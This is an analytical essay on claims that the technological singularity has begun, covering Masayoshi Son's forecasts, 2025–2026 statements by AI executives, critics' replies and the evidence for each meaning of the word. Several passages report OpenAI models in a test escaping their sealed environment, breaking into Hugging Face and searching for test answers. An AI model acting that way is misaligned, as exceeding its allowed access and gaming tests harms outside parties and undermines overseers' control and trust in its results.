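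Son repeated the forecast on 27 February 2017 at the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Reports of the speech conflict. Total Telecom (2017) reports that he predicted computers with an IQ of 10,000 in 30 years, compared with 100 for an average person. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, gives the figure as 1,000 times the average human, which would be an IQ of 100,000. The Drum's *Softbank CEO at MWC* (2017) gives the timescale as 20 years. Total Telecom also reports 30-fold growth in the number of transistors, while McLellan (2017), in *MWC*, reports millionfold growth.

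No transcript of the speech appears to be public, but the company's slides from November 2015 settle most of this. They compare an average IQ of 100 with 10,000 for AI, and show transistors rising from 3 billion in 2010 to 3 quadrillion in 2040, a factor of a million. Futurism quotes Son as saying "in the next 30 years", so he was predicting an IQ of 10,000 by about 2047. The Drum's figure may come from another forecast he made that day, reported by Fortune (2017), that Arm would deliver about a trillion chips over 20 years.

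Son repeated it that October at an investment conference in Riyadh. IBTimes UK's *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity', create AI with IQ of 10,000* quotes him as calling the singularity a "tipping point, crossing point" and saying there was "no more doubt" about it.

Son's count of transistors does not lead to this date. In Barcelona, according to McLellan, he defined the singularity as the day computers exceed the power of the human brain, and he expected a chip to have more transistors than the brain has neurons in 2018. If the count measured the brain's power, the singularity would have been due that year. SoftBank's slides show both 3 quadrillion transistors and an IQ of 10,000, but no calculation that connects them.

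### What an IQ of 10,000 would mean

An IQ score shows how a person's test result compares with those of people of a similar age. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. SoftBank's chart uses the same scale, in steps of 15 from 55 to 145. The axis ends three steps above the average, while a score of 10,000 is 660 steps above it.

On a bell curve, about one person in 8 billion scores above 195, so in a world of 8.3 billion people the scale ends at about that score. The slides give Albert Einstein an IQ of 190 and Leonardo da Vinci 205, although Leonardo died almost four centuries before the first intelligence tests. A score of 205 would occur about once in 780 billion people, several times as many as have ever lived. A score of 10,000 would occur about once in a number of people more than 94,000 digits long. No test could be calibrated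 to give such a score, so the figure does not measure anything.

IQ scores also can't be compared as multiples. A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. IBTimes UK nevertheless reported that AI would surpass human intelligence "by over 100 times", apparently by dividing 10,000 by 100. Some early tests divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied the result by 100, so a ten-year-old would have needed a mental age of 1,000 to score 10,000.

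Son may have meant only that machines would be far more intelligent than anyone alive. That claim is meaningful, but the number adds nothing to it.

### From the singularity to AGI and ASI

In October 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Son switched to the AI companies' terms. He told SoftBank's annual conference that AGI would arrive within ten years and ASI in 20. CNN carried a Reuters report that treated "singularity" as his usual term for AGI and said he had never given a timeline before, although he had been giving one for the singularity since 2016.

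| Date | Word | Level claimed | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Singularity | Beyond the human brain | 30 | 2046 |
| February and October 2017 | Singularity | An IQ of 10,000 | 30 | 2047 |
| October 2023 | AGI | Ten times all human intelligence | Within 10 | By 2033 |
| October 2023 | ASI | 10,000 times human intelligence | 20 | 2043 |
| June 2024 | AGI | Ten times human intelligence | 3 to 5 | 2027 to 2029 |
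| June 2024 | ASI | 10,000 times human intelligence | 10 | 2034 |
| June 2025 | ASI | 10,000 times human intelligence | About 10 | 2035 |
| June 2026 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times human intelligence | 2 | 2028 |

Son kept the number 10,000 when he changed his vocabulary, but he now used it as a multiple of human intelligence instead of an IQ score. If one divides IQs as IBTimes UK did, the later claim is a hundred times larger.

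It is also unclear what the multiples refer to. If intelligence simply adds up across people, Son's AGI of October 2023, ten times as intelligent as all of humanity, would equal about 80 billion people. An ASI 10,000 times as intelligent as one person would equal only 10,000 people, although Son presented it as more advanced than the AGI. The forecast is consistent only if both multiples refer to all of humanity.

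But by the following June, Son's multiples seemed to refer to one person. In *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*, Robson (2024) reports that AGI would be just ten times smarter than humans. In *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial*, Daniel (2024) describes an ASI 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person on the planet. If the intelligence of individuals can be added together, as assumed earlier, the standard for AGI had fallen by a factor of 8 billion, while the expected wait had fallen by about half. Son or the reporters may have been speaking loosely. Either way, the dates alone cannot show whether he had become more optimistic about AI or chosen an easier target.

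Son gave a new reason for his forecast in June 2026. He told CNBC that AI would build OpenAI's next model because people would no longer be smart enough, and that each model would then produce the next. The result would be "exponentially smarter than all of us", according to Asianet Newsable. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which depends on the size of each improvement rather than on transistor counts. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was still too weak to produce such an explosion.

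DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, reports that Son also described his earlier ten-year estimate as cautious and said the figure in his mind had been four years. If he meant his June 2025 forecast, his private date moved only from 2029 to 2028, while his public date moved from 2035 to 2028. Son's record as a forecaster is hard to judge if he gives shareholders one estimate and later says he believed another.

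In the same period Son introduced the phrase "zebra AGI", after the animal's stripes, for systems that beat people in some fields and fall behind in others. Researchers often call such abilities "jagged". "Zebra AGI" describes today's systems better than "crossing point" does, because machines overtake people at different tasks in different decades. Computers surpassed people at multiplication long before they did at chess, so the singularity in Son's original sense has no single date unless he says which tasks count.

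According to DonanımHaber, he expected AI to outperform people on 70 to 80 percent of topics within two years, and to be about ten times as capable as an average person on them. It also reports that he expected systems 10,000 times as powerful as human intelligence in the same period. He seems not to have explained how he reconciled the tenfold and 10,000-fold estimates.

The claim about 70 to 80 percent of topics is the easiest to test. Someone would have to publish a list of topics now, choose a representative group of people, and have independent judges compare the people's answers with a machine's in June 2028. To make a claim that AI will be some number of times as intelligent as humans testable, Son would also need to define a unit. He could say that a machine will do a stated range of work as well as a competent person but 10,000 times as fast, so that one day of its work would equal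 about 40 years of a person's. He would have to state the range because a pocket calculator already meets this standard for long division. A claim about ten times all human intelligence would be much harder to test, because nobody can set all of humanity the same task.

### The investments

Son had wanted Arm for more than a decade before he bought it for about $32 billion. VentureBeat reports that, to pay for it, SoftBank sold stakes in the games companies Supercell and GungHo and some of its shares in the Chinese retailer Alibaba. In Barcelona, he said the growth in computers' ability was "why I acquired ARM" (The Japan Times, 2017).

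SoftBank next raised the Vision Fund with Saudi Arabia and other backers. Tokyo Forum's *Son Masayoshi* puts the first round, in May 2017, at over $97 billion. Son explained the fund in the same way, and The Kurzweil Library's *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity* (2017) quotes him as saying that he was "in a hurry — to aggregate the cash, to invest".

Some of the fund's investments had no obvious link to the singularity. At SoftBank's conference in July 2017, Son appeared with two of the fund's new companies, one that made navigation software for robots and one that grew crops indoors (BloombergQuint, 2017). The fund later put billions into WeWork, which rented out shared offices. Daniel reports that the fund lost $27 billion in the year to March 2022 and $32 billion the following year. The singularity gives investors little help in choosing between companies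 if it can justify investments this different.

The more recent investments are much closer to the forecast. In January 2025 SoftBank, OpenAI and other partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. By October 2026 SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, for about 13 percent of the company. Constantin reports that the last $10 billion came from the largest sale of high-yield corporate bonds on record. Such bonds pay more interest because lenders see a greater risk of not being repaid.

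There is a good case that Son is sincere. He predicted machines more capable than the brain in 2010, when few investors cared about AI, and he says he first imagined them at 19, when he saw a computer chip. He gave up other valuable holdings to buy Arm. In 2024 he told shareholders that he was "born to realize ASI" and that he had cried because he had not yet achieved anything.

He also profits when other people believe him. CIO Dive pointed out in 2017 that Arm and the Vision Fund gave him good reason to promote AI. He spoke in Barcelona while raising the fund, and in Riyadh to an audience that included his largest backers. In a letter to shareholders, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026), he denies that there is an AI bubble and complains that SoftBank's shares are worth 37 trillion yen, half the value of its 74 trillion yen in assets. If investors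 came to share his view of AI, that gap might close.

The two readings are compatible, since a person who believes in a product may be the best at selling it. Son's investments are better evidence than his statements, but that evidence is mixed. Buying Arm suggests conviction, but in 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell it to Nvidia for $40 billion in cash and shares, and the deal failed only because regulators opposed it. The reason for owning Arm has also changed. In 2017 Son stressed the trillion chips it would supply for everyday objects, a market that has grown more slowly than he expected. In his 2026 letter he stresses the processors that AI agents need in data centres.

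Son's financial target is much less dramatic than his forecast of superintelligence. In the letter, he aims for SoftBank's assets to reach 1,000 trillion yen in 2042, about 14 times their present value. That requires growth of 18 percent a year, compared with about 22 percent a year over the previous 16 years. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 and the world economy then grew by 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, world output would be 39 times as large by 2042. Son may be giving a cautious figure again, or may not expect superintelligence to affect growth so strongly. But the value of his investments is poor evidence for or against his forecast, because SoftBank could reach the target without a singularity, and an investor could make a fortune from Arm just because people wanted more chips.

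### The warning of October 2026

On 4 October 2026, at an event in Kyoto, Son said that superintelligence could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands. Business Today reports that he called on governments to jointly regulate the technology and put safeguards in place. According to Constantin, Bloomberg found the remark uncharacteristic and linked it to recent security breaches by AI models.

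He had already given such a warning in October 2016, when he told reporters that the singularity "in the wrong way could be super dangerous" and compared it to fire, which is useful or harmful depending on how people use it. The call for governments to act together was a bigger change. When asked about danger in Barcelona in 2017, he had said that people could make AI a partner if they used it well. He also cited Oxford academics' list of twelve threats to civilisation and argued that AI, one of the twelve, could help with the other eleven.

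The phrase "in the wrong hands" covers people who misuse a machine, but not a machine that causes harm nobody intended. Son seems to have had both dangers in mind, because he also said in Kyoto that people no longer had the "luxury" of fighting one another when powerful AI was a much larger threat. His June letter had dealt with the second danger mainly by definition, saying that ASI must be more than high intelligence and must work in harmony with human morality. Under that definition, an extremely intelligent, hostile machine would not count as ASI, but it would be just as dangerous.

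Nine days after the Kyoto event, NextBigWhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) summarised an undated video interview in which Son argued for developing AI faster. He suggested that "good" AI agents could deal with harmful ones, and that society could set rules for AI as it does for cars. The summary is not entirely reliable, because it attributes to him a remark about "portfolio companies" such as Chamberlain, a garage-door opener maker that belongs to a different investment firm, Blackstone. The interview may also predate the Kyoto event, so it does not show that he changed his mind within nine days.

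Faster development and regulation can go together, as they did with cars, which became both faster and safer. But new car models have to meet safety standards before they go on sale, and a similar rule for AI would delay any model that failed. Son does not say in either report whether he would accept such a delay.

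## Technology leaders say the singularity has begun, 2025 to 2026

By June 2026, several technology executives had gone from predicting the singularity to saying that it had begun or was close. Masayoshi Son still predicted that superintelligence was two years away.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "near the singularity; unclear which side" | Left open on purpose |
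| 10 June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | A gradual change that nobody can reverse |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | "we have entered the singularity" | Not stated |
| 20 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "in the foothills of the singularity" | An event still to come |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Not stated |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Not stated |
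| 19 August 2026 | Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" | A break in business trends |
| 17 October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | Progress too fast for people to follow |

According to Shivam, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman on 23 March 2026 that he believed AGI had effectively arrived. Lists of announcements that the singularity has begun often include this remark, but Huang was talking about AGI. Someone can believe AGI has arrived and still expect machines to improve slowly from now on.

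### Altman's three statements

In January 2025, Altman posted a six-word story on X. He said it could be about the idea that we live in a simulation, or about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. On the second reading, nobody could confidently announce that moment while it was happening.

Five months later, Altman was more certain in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". In its opening line, about the event horizon, he claims that there is no way back. In the rest of the essay, he describes smooth exponential progress that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is Kurzweil's picture adjusted to account for Kelly's objection. This fits poorly with the event horizon image, because a smooth exponential has no point of no return. Altman also described AI tools that help researchers build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".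 Shivam points out that Altman carefully distinguished this from a system that updates its own code without human help.

In the essay, Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could find novel insights, and such systems arrived that year, at least in mathematics.

The third statement came in an episode of the podcast Relentless. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman as adding, "This is the moment." He said that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) reports that Altman and his colleagues used to discuss that moment "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". Altman expected the result to be "hugely positive" and called some rival companies' visions of the future terrifying.

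He does not say in either report what had put the world in the singularity, so the reporters supplied their own meanings. Zahn took it to mean the point at which AI can improve itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez took it to mean AI that surpasses humans.

The timing also affected how people understood him. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped the sealed test environment and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the models over several days.

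### Musk and Hassabis

In his July post, Musk was replying to someone else's list of recent AI advances, which included the Hugging Face break-in. Live Science reports that he pointed to systems that had hacked outside computers and to others that had solved open problems in mathematics. The hacking is evidence about how well people can control AI systems and the mathematics is evidence about the systems' abilities, but Musk did not say which of them makes a singularity.

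Shivam describes Musk as endorsing Altman's view, but Musk posted three days before the podcast came out. Marcus thinks Altman was copying Musk, who had said much the same in January 2026, in 2025 and as early as 2017. If Musk has been saying it for nine years, his repeating it in 2026 is weak evidence that anything changed that year.

Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the most cautious statement of the group. He spoke of the foothills of the singularity after Google's developer conference in May, and Shivam reports that he called the current progress in AI agents a dress rehearsal for it. Marcus, who rejects the other announcements, considers this one "safer". It is also hard to prove wrong, because it leaves open how long this early stage will last and how large the eventual change will be.

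### Stripe's letter

Patrick Collison and his brother John founded Stripe, which processes payments for more than 5 million businesses. Patrick was counting the days of the singularity months before the company wrote to investors about it. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, he says the company opened the previous day by declaring it "day 119 of the singularity", which was 29 April if counted from 1 January.

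In their letter (Stripe, 2026), the Collisons and their co-signatory call the singularity "a fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term". They write that they "decided" it had begun on 1 January and have since run the company on that basis. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes the sentence differently, as saying that the world "had entered the singularity". The difference matters because the letter presents the date as a working assumption. The Collisons set aside the "millenarian forecasts" that usually accompany the word and say they have simply seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a jump in the rate at which people start companies.

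According to Stripe figures reported by Kahn, the number of companies incorporated through Atlas, its service for founders, more than doubled in 2026, and new sign-ups rose by half. The typical new customer was also earning 50 percent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. National growth was smaller. Using Census Bureau data, the Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the number of larger ones. Stripe admits that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it, so some of its growth reflects who its customers are.

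A rise in one-person firms fits the idea that AI agents let people run a business without hiring anyone. But such a change could happen with machines far less capable than people, as it did when online marketplaces made it easy to open a shop. In the letter, the Collisons also invite investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size, but give no date. Reaching that size would take about 78 years at 3 percent annual growth and about nine years at 30 percent.

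The letter announced Stripe's largest acquisition, OpenRouter, a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models. The Collisons also used the word "singularity" to make a business argument, writing that being a private company was a growing advantage amid "the vicissitudes of the singularity". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this to mean that any sale of shares to the public was on indefinite hold.

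### Clark's lecture

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case. On 17 October he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture in Bangkok, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. He sent the text to his newsletter readers two days later, in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). It defines the singularity as a time when AI makes science and technology move so fast that "it is hard for humans to keep up". *Import AI 480* gives a tighter version, in which progress moves faster than people can "parse out and make sense of it".

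Clark quoted Vinge, who thought greater-than-human intelligence would cause the singularity. Clark's definition keeps the effect Vinge described but requires neither that cause nor an intelligence explosion. In a public conversation before the lecture, reported by Wisdom of Crowds, Clark said that recursive self-improvement might arrive this decade and named 2028 when pressed. He can therefore consistently say that the singularity has begun and that the intelligence explosion Good described has not.

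He relied mostly on test results. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, came out in January 2025, the best AI system scored 8 percent. By October 2026 the best score was 67.7 percent. On FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2 percent to 94 percent in under two years.

His best example was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems that physicists around the world had written. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties. When the organisers looked into the model's mistakes, its responses still marked some of the official answers as wrong, and in several cases the physicists found subtle errors in their own calculations. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

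This is impressive, since the model could not have read the answers anywhere. However, the organisers checked only the problems where the model and the expert disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that both made. Clark argues that success at frontier science takes creativity, and that a creative system should do well at many other things, including AI research. A good score on TheoPhysEval shows skill at solving problems that an expert has already set and solved, but research also involves choosing problems worth solving.

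Clark imagines the 10 million human scientists each supervising a hundred virtual ones, a billion in all, and warns that laboratories and equipment would quickly run short. He therefore urged governments to build laboratories and robots, as he had urged them for ten years to build power stations and data centres. But if experiments have to wait for equipment, science as a whole will speed up much less than one would expect from the number of scientists.

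### The $44 trillion economy

Clark also told the economists in Bangkok that "singularity-esque conditions" could take American output to $44 trillion by 2030 if AI could do a broad range of tasks by itself and spread quickly. Asianet Newsable gives the current figure as $30.77 trillion. That is a rise of 43 percent, which averages about 9.4 percent a year over four years, or 7.4 percent over five years if the starting figure is for 2025, as seems likely. Either rate is several times the recent growth rate, but less than half of the 20 percent that Nordhaus counts as a singularity.

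The number comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which Clark heads. The paper describes three scenarios for 2030 and gives no probabilities for them.

| Scenario | US output in 2030, in 2025 prices | Gain over an economy without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
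| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% |

Clark used the third, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth climbs to 15 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in about five years. Almost 20 percent of cognitive workers there are unemployed, and wages fall from 60 percent of all income today to 45 percent.

Almost all of this growth comes from AI doing work that people do now, and very little comes from science. Korinek and colleagues found that faster discovery of new ideas adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks. Clark's most quoted figure describes very cheap office work, although his lecture was about runaway science.

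Korinek and colleagues say that their estimate for innovation is probably too low because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. For the same reason, they write, the model "cannot generate the singularities" of growth theory. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, the extreme scenario also assumes that AI systems can repeatedly improve themselves. The figure therefore shows what might follow from such self-improvement and is not evidence that it is happening.

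### The replies

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's remark, and Shivam reports what they said. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did not believe the threshold had been passed and doubted that Altman believed it. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the singularity means self-improving AI, Altman cannot expect it in 2028 and also think it arrived in July 2026. Russell's objection counts against Zahn's reading of the podcast, but it is weaker if Altman meant the gentle, gradual singularity in his essay.

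Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, objected that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He is right if "singularity" means what Good or Vinge meant by it. But Kurzweil made rapid progress the main part of his definition, and the Collisons and Clark use the word in a sense closer to his.

Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning after their training ends. The Week quotes him comparing such a system to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Experts quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gave the same reason for answering no. The limitation is real, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better one, and the new machine could learn everything during its own training. A lack of continual learning would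 probably slow recursive self-improvement without ruling it out.

Self-improvement is easier to observe than the event horizon that Bostrom compared the singularity to. While self-improvement is happening, a laboratory can record how long each advance takes and how much of the work people did.

Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives. His argument matters for who is responsible for what AI does. It doesn't count against an intelligence explosion, because engineers could give a machine the objective of building a better machine.

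Only James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman. He thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and keep itself running. But these models were pursuing a task people had assigned, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

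Jackson's argument is more convincing. Software can escape its makers' control without being intelligent. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread across the early Internet far faster than he had intended, and nobody called it a singularity. In July 2026 the models showed a new skill in adapting when a route was blocked, which is a good reason to worry about control whether or not the event is called a singularity.

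Gary Marcus went through several definitions and rejected all of them. People can still switch AI off, he wrote, and the Hugging Face attack would not have happened if OpenAI had used its ordinary safeguards. Some firms that replaced staff with AI were quietly hiring again. He also compared current systems against ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. By his count, AI could do at most two.

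Marcus accepts that superintelligence may come, though probably not this decade, and doubts that anyone will ever look back on one moment as the singularity. In July he complained that none of the executives had defined the word, which was fair at the time, but the Collisons and Clark have since said what they mean by it.

### Checking the claim, meaning by meaning

Whether the singularity has begun depends on what the speaker means by the word, and some meanings are much easier to satisfy than others. The table's last column separates companies' reports about themselves from outsiders' measurements.

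| Meaning | What would show it | Latest evidence | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining self-improvement | AI research keeps speeding up without extra people or chips | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research, with no sustained doubling of pace | The company itself |
| Superhuman ability across the board | Machines beat the best people at nearly every intellectual task | 98% on new physics problems, 36% on tasks in real time | Outside researchers |
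| Accelerating change | Doubling times keep shrinking | Time horizons double about every four months, down from seven; Epoch's index climbs at a steady rate | Outside researchers |
| Prediction horizon | Informed forecasts become no better than guesses | Long-range forecasts differ by decades, but short-range trends have held | Outside forecasters |
| Progress too fast to follow | A growing pile of results that nobody has understood | 722 mathematical papers that may take years to work through | Company output, outside reaction |
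| Economic singularity | Output grows by 20% or 30% a year | About 2% a year in the United States | Official statistics |
| Merging with machines | Implants that make healthy people more intelligent | Implants that help paralysed people use a computer | Companies and hospitals |

**Self-improvement.** Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part.

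If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to lead half the work and do it in no time, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling. The 1.35 figure leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, so the true gain may be larger. Even a doubling would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner.

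Shivam reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model achieved a 52-fold speedup on an internal test of making training code run faster, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person. In a research problem on AI safety, a team of Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic said that its models still had poor judgement about which goals to pursue. It concluded that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

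People have a small lead over AI agents on FrontierML, an outside test that Clark included among several new benchmarks in *Import AI 482* and the issue before it. The test gives an AI agent a budget for data and computing power to build models for 21 tasks. With $200 a task, a human researcher raised the average score by 66.1 points and the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, raised it by 58.8. With $10 a task, the gap was wider, at 56 points to 45.4. An agent with $200 therefore did slightly better than a person with $10, so at these prices a laboratory could close the gap by spending more on the agent.

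Mirendil, a start-up that used AI agents in place of most of a training team, wrote that it was closer than ever to "fully autonomous recursive self-improvement" but had not yet reached it. This admission is more convincing than most claims that the singularity has begun, because the company gains nothing from it and has every reason to claim as much as it can.

**Ability in every intellectual activity.** Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so one clear weakness is enough to rule a machine out. Clark's newsletter describes such a weakness in its coverage of Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks in which the situation changes while the system is thinking. One task, for example, is to buy a ticket before it sells out. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 36 percent. When the clock stopped while the models thought, the stronger ones passed 70 to 80 percent, so slowness caused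 most of their failures.

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked AI agents to measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator, without warning them that it was sometimes wrong. When the simulator left out some real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their normal settings. A year earlier, few people would have expected any model to manage this. Still, most of the models missed a fault that a careful graduate student would be expected to notice.

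The announcements are best supported if "singularity" means accelerating change. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Shivam puts it at about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and about twelve hours for the best model in early 2026, a 180-fold rise that implies a doubling roughly every three months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses more cautious doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months. METR had found a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

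A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four could be the early part of a hyperbolic curve. It could also be the result of a single large improvement in 2024, such as training models to reason at length, followed by exponential growth at a faster rate. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether the doubling time fell again in 2026, but they can no longer learn this from METR's chart. In May, METR warned that its tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and the best models had already reached that length. Most of the tasks are also in software, where AI is strongest.

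The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, can still distinguish between the most capable models. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen steadily by 14 or 15 points a year, with no second acceleration in the figures up to September 2026. This supports a single step up in the rate of progress over hyperbolic growth. The evidence is not decisive, because a point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of ability, so equal gains in score could reflect growing gains in ability.

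Releases have become more frequent. Anthropic released two successive major Claude models 444 days apart in 2024 and 2025, and averaged about 60 days between major models in 2026. But companies choose when to release a model and what to call it, so the interval reflects marketing as much as progress.

**The prediction horizon.** Experts disagree widely about the long run. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. A month later the median prediction on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was October 2032. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Scientists consulted by Live Science thought superintelligence could take decades and would need breakthroughs that are still hypothetical. Even for 2030, the output gain in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is about 20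 times that in their modest one.

But disagreement on this scale is not new. At the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, estimates of the brain's power differed by a factor of about ten million. If there were a real prediction horizon, people who follow AI closely would start to forecast less accurately than simple guesses would, first about the next decade and then about the next year. So far the short-range record looks fairly good. The AI Futures Project had to shorten its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months, but the trend it was following continued. Altman's forecast for 2026 also came roughly true, which counts against the idea that he crossed an event horizon in 2025.

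Some evidence, mainly from mathematics, supports Clark's use of the word to mean progress too fast to follow. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians expect to spend months or years working through them. Clark describes another case, in which a start-up's AI system took under three days to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it.

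The difficulty is that many of the results are important and nobody yet understands how the machine reached them. Lean can confirm in hours that a proof is correct, but a person may need months to learn anything from it. The number of papers is not the difficulty, since mathematicians already post thousands online every month.

If mathematicians work through the papers by 2028 and teach the main ideas to their students, the backlog will look like the ones that followed earlier bursts of discovery. If it grows every year and spreads to biology and physics, Clark will have a strong case for calling it a singularity. An objection that Damien Sullivan raised in 1998 also applies to Clark's definition. No one person has been able to follow all of science for a very long time, so "we humans" must mean specialists in each field, and most fields have not yet had a month like the one mathematics had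 in October.

Official figures for economic growth show nothing resembling a singularity. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) describes the 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario as more than seven times the current pace, which is therefore about 2 percent. Korinek and colleagues call the effects on the labour market so far "relatively muted". They say this could mean that AI's effects will stay modest or that a much larger change is only just starting.

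It is not yet possible to tell from the data which scenario is right, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to show which path the economy is on, unless some other shock hides it. AI's economic effect depends heavily on how fast businesses adopt it. Anton Korinek told Michigan Public that AI that can do amazing things will have no economic effect if nobody uses it. Stripe's 41 percent revenue growth in the first half of 2026 does not show that the whole economy is growing much faster, because one company can grow that fast in an economy that is barely speeding up.

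Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean the merging of people with machines. Marcus is one of the few critics to check whether this has happened, and he concludes that it clearly has not yet. Kahn reports that Musk and Altman have both said people may eventually have to merge with computers to keep control of them. Neither claimed in 2026 that this had started.

The implants that exist are medical devices. In 2024 Neuralink, which Musk co-founded, said that its first patient, who is paralysed, could control a cursor at 8 bits per second. That is less than a tenth of the 100 bits per second that Vinge thought in 1993 would help stroke victims. The implant let the patient use a computer again but did not increase his intelligence.

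## How the vagueness of the word affects debate about the long run

"Singularity" is ambiguous because it has several separate meanings, as "bank" does. Most of these meanings are also vague, because nobody has said exactly when they start to apply. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by giving a definition, but the definition will still be vague unless it includes a threshold. Jack Clark defined the word for his audience in Bangkok, but "hard for humans to keep up" doesn't specify how hard, or for how many people.

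A vague word does no harm in clear cases. A million grains of sand are certainly a heap, even though nobody knows how many it takes to make one. But a vague word causes problems in unclear cases, which include most claims about AI in 2026.

### From one meaning to another

*Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (Eliot, 2020) identifies three meanings in common use: AI that matches human intelligence, AI that exceeds it, and an intelligence explosion. Some people require only one of these, others two or all three, which makes seven possible definitions. Lawyers have since added a "legal singularity", the point at which data and software remove all uncertainty about what the law requires.

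With so many meanings available, an argument can start with evidence for one and end with a conclusion about another. For example:

1. The length of task that AI agents can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with seven months before.
2. Accelerating technological progress is the singularity.
3. The singularity has therefore begun.
4. Once the singularity begins, machines improve themselves and people can no longer steer events.
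5. New rules for AI are therefore pointless.

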